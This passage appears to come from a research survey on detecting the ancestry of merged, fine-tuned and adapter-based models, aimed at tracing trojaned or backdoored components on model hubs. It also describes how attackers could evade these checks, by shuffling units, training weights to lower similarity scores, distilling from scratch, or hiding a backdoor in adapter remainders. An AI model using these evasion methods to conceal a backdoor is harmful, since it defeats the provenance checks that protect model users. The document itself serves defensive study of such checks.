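TIES and DARE do more than add up task vectors, so their merges never fit the formula exactly. If DARE keeps 60% of the entries, its random error is about 0.8 times as large as the task vector ($\sqrt{1/0.6 - 1} \approx 0.82$). If it keeps 10%, the error is three times as large as the task vector. These errors average out over half a million weights, so the coefficients can still be recovered, but the leftover error is large even when the list of parents is complete.

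Bin Adil and Aamir expect the distortions from TIES to average out as well. This is less certain, because TIES favours components with larger changes. Such a component could have more influence than its stated coefficient implies, and the fit might recover either the stated coefficient or the actual influence.

In the one test on such a merge, the tool closely estimated the coefficients of Monarch-7B, which combines three fine-tunes using both methods. The published coefficients are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But it labelled the result ambiguous, because the three-parent mixture removed only 22% of the error left by the best single parent. The tool reports a merge only if the reduction is at least 30%, since adding an irrelevant second parent to an ordinary fine-tune can remove about 25% of the error by chance. A small undeclared component could also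 go unnoticed in the large unexplained remainder.

The tool's answer also depends on which candidate ancestors are listed. When the list for AlphaMonarch-7B included its immediate parent, the tool gave that parent a coefficient of 1.000. When the list included only more distant ancestors, the tool spread the weight among them and gave one a coefficient of 0.44, which does not correspond to anything the assembler did.

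A hub would therefore benefit from sampling every upload in advance. A stored sample takes up about 1.5 megabytes, so samples of all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face in July 2026 would need roughly 4.4 terabytes. At two minutes per sample, a hundred computers could collect them in about 40 days. If someone later identified a trojaned component, the hub could test whether it was a parent of each model in the same family, even if the uploader had deleted the original.

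### Three other questions about ancestry

Three other methods from 2026 answer different questions and need different kinds of access.

| Method | Question | What it needs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual signatures | Do two models share ancestry? | Both models' weights | Correct for 3 related and 7 unrelated models in a Llama 2 test |
| Witness overlap | Which model came first? | Both models' weights and those of a third relative | 95.3% of decisions correct |
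| Fine-tuning path inference | What is the whole family tree? | Token probabilities and examples of every training task | 74.0% of parents correct with the original training examples, 55.8% with similar ones |

### Do two models share ancestry?

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, look at the two matrices through which information enters and leaves each feed-forward part, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$. Their product $M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ is a square matrix with $d$ rows. Training gives it a strong component along the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Unrelated models develop this component too, so Thakur and Khoury subtract it:

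$$R = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\,I ,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. They then compare the remainders $R$ of the two models layer by layer and average the cosine similarities. Two models count as related if their score is higher than any score between the reference model and independently trained ones.

When the method compared other models with Llama 2, Llama 2's chat version and the chat model Vicuna both scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, which had gone through much more training, scored 0.336. The seven unrelated models with closely matching architectures all scored 0.0004 or less. The method also separated related from unrelated models perfectly in tests on small GPT-2 models, even after pruning had removed 70% of the weights.

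A high score is less informative when the suspect is a merge. Two fine-tunes of Llama 2 are related through Llama 2, so a trojaned fine-tune and a merge from the same family would probably score high whether or not the merge contained the trojan. In 40 tests on small networks that mixed the reference model with an unrelated one, the score rose with the reference model's share of the mixture. But the models in a community merge are usually related.

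The method also gives two models the same score regardless of which came first, so it cannot identify the parent. This matters for backdoors because, as Ogawa and colleagues point out, a parent passes its vulnerabilities on to its children but does not acquire theirs.

### Which model came first?

In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) find the direction of descent by bringing in a third member of the family, called the witness. Picture a parent at the point (0, 0), with one child at (3, 0) and another at (0, 4). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. From the first child, the parent lies in the direction (−3, 0) and the second child in the direction (−3, 4). These directions have a cosine similarity of

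$$\frac{(-3)(-3) + 0\cdot 4}{3 \times 5} = 0.6 .$$

The method calculates this similarity from each of the two models and picks the one with the lower value as the parent.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models from 16 families. With one witness, it identified the right parent in 95.3% of decisions. Averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%, and a variant that compares only the strongest directions of change reached 100%. The answers used for scoring came from Hugging Face model pages, so they depend on the same unverified declarations that such methods are meant to check.

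The method can fail when the two children changed in similar ways, or when the witness moved much further from the parent than the child did. If $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of their changes and $\lambda$ is the size of the child's change divided by the witness's, the child has the higher value only when

$$\rho < \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

In one failure, the witness had moved about 114,000 times as far as the child. An attacker who planted a backdoor with very small edits could cause the same problem.

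Distinguishing parent-child pairs from sibling pairs was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. Li and colleagues also merged pairs of siblings and tested whether the method could distinguish the merge from the family's base model. With one witness, it was right about 96–97% of the time. This confirms that the merge descends from the base, but doesn't identify the components.

### Reconstructing a tree through an interface

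Some companies let people use a model without releasing its weights. Ogawa and colleagues' fine-tuning path inference can still be applied to such a model, because it needs only an interface that reports the probability the model assigns to each token of a given answer. Fine-tuning on a task makes the answers in its training data more probable, and the model's descendants partly keep that increase.

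Suppose model A is a base model fine-tuned on mathematics, model B is A fine-tuned further on translation, and model C is the same base model fine-tuned on summarising. The table shows, in arbitrary units, how B's fit to each task differs from that of each possible parent.

| Possible parent of B | Mathematics | Translation | Summarising | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
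| A | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Only B's true parent differs from it on exactly one task. The score is therefore the largest increase minus either the second-largest increase or the largest decrease, whichever is greater. An algorithm then finds the family tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each. The method identified 74.0% of parents correctly when given the original training examples, compared with 62.0% for a method based on the similarity of the models' outputs. With other examples of the same tasks, the figures were 55.8% and 50.7%. On the trees built from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with these other examples fell to 23.3%, not far above the 17% expected by chance.

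An investigator tracing a trojaned component would seldom have the attacker's training examples, so the lower figures are more relevant. The method also assumes that the investigator has every model in the tree and knows all the tasks used in training. It leaves out merges, because each model in the tree can have only one parent. If the weights are available, it is better to use them, since just measuring the distance between the models' weights recovered every parent–child link in these trees, though not which model in each pair was the parent.

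Results for image generators are less encouraging. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared 13 public models and five merges, and found a correlation of only 0.46 between its measured distances and those in the known family tree.

### Disguised weights and distilled models

Anyone who re-uploads a model can shuffle the units inside a feed-forward layer and reorder both weight matrices to match. The model still gives the same outputs, but comparing its weights position by position with the original's no longer works. This defeats three of modelDNA's four comparisons, and only the comparison of singular values still works.

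Residual signatures are not affected, because the shuffle cancels out in the product. If the matrix $P$ represents the shuffle,

$$(W_{\text{out}}P^{\top})(P\,W_{\text{in}}) = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}} .$$

Thakur and Khoury confirmed this on fine-tuned versions of four public language models. Shuffling removed more than 93% of the signal from a direct comparison of weights but left their score unchanged.

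This disguise is of little use to an attacker who wants people to merge a component, because averaging only works when the models' units are in the same order. It is more useful for hiding the origin of a finished merge.

An attacker can also train the weights to lower the residual score. In a small test network, lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model increased the network's error by 1.5%, which many attackers would accept. Lowering it clearly below that level increased the error by 12%. Nobody has yet reported the equivalent figures for a large language model.

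These weight comparisons cannot detect distillation if the distilled model starts from new weights, because it inherits none of the original model's. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, distilled models scored about 0.002, the same as unrelated ones. A distilled model that had also learned the hidden behaviour would therefore look unrelated to the trojaned original.

### Adapters and experts

An adapter file contains only a change to a base model, so an investigator can't compare it directly with complete models. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) compares it with other adapters instead. The researchers trained adapters for several versions of CLIP and found that adapters for different versions pointed in almost unrelated directions, even when they had learned the same task. Adapters for the same version tended to be more alike, and the researchers used this similarity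 to identify the base of an unlabelled adapter.

They also used these directions to find known adapters inside a sum of several, leaving any unregistered adapter in an unexplained remainder. With a LoRATK upload, this approach should find the original author's adapter and leave the added backdoor in the remainder. However, the main experiment combined adapters made for different bases, while assemblers usually combine adapters for one base. Separately trained adapters for the same base and task can resemble each other enough to look like reuse.

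Experts in a mixture can be easier or harder to trace than merged checkpoints, depending on how the assembler made them. If the assembler copied each feed-forward part unchanged, an investigator can compare every expert with the suspected source. Some recipes prevent this direct comparison. *SPRI* (2026) describes variants that add noise to the copied weights or replace some of them with new random values. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) builds each expert from 1,024 randomly chosen units out of the original 14,336, in a different order each time, so the positions no longer line up. That model starts with the original attention matrices, so an investigator can compare those instead.

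In the best-known case, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compared how the spread of attention weights changes from layer to layer in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. It found a correlation of 0.927 and concluded that Huawei had upcycled the Alibaba model. Huawei denied doing so. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, unrelated models typically have correlations of 0.3 to 0.7, so 0.927 is unusually high, but they treat such results as statistical evidence, not proof.

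### Known parents can still be trojaned

Identifying every parent of a merge does not show that any of them is clean. modelDNA's 37 reference models are base models from established developers, so a correct match with one of them would not rule out a backdoor added during fine-tuning.

Descent from a trojaned component doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since merging or further training may have removed the backdoor. Recovered merge coefficients, like declared ones, can help a hub decide which descendants to test first. But the hub doesn't know which descendants to look for until someone has identified the trojaned component.
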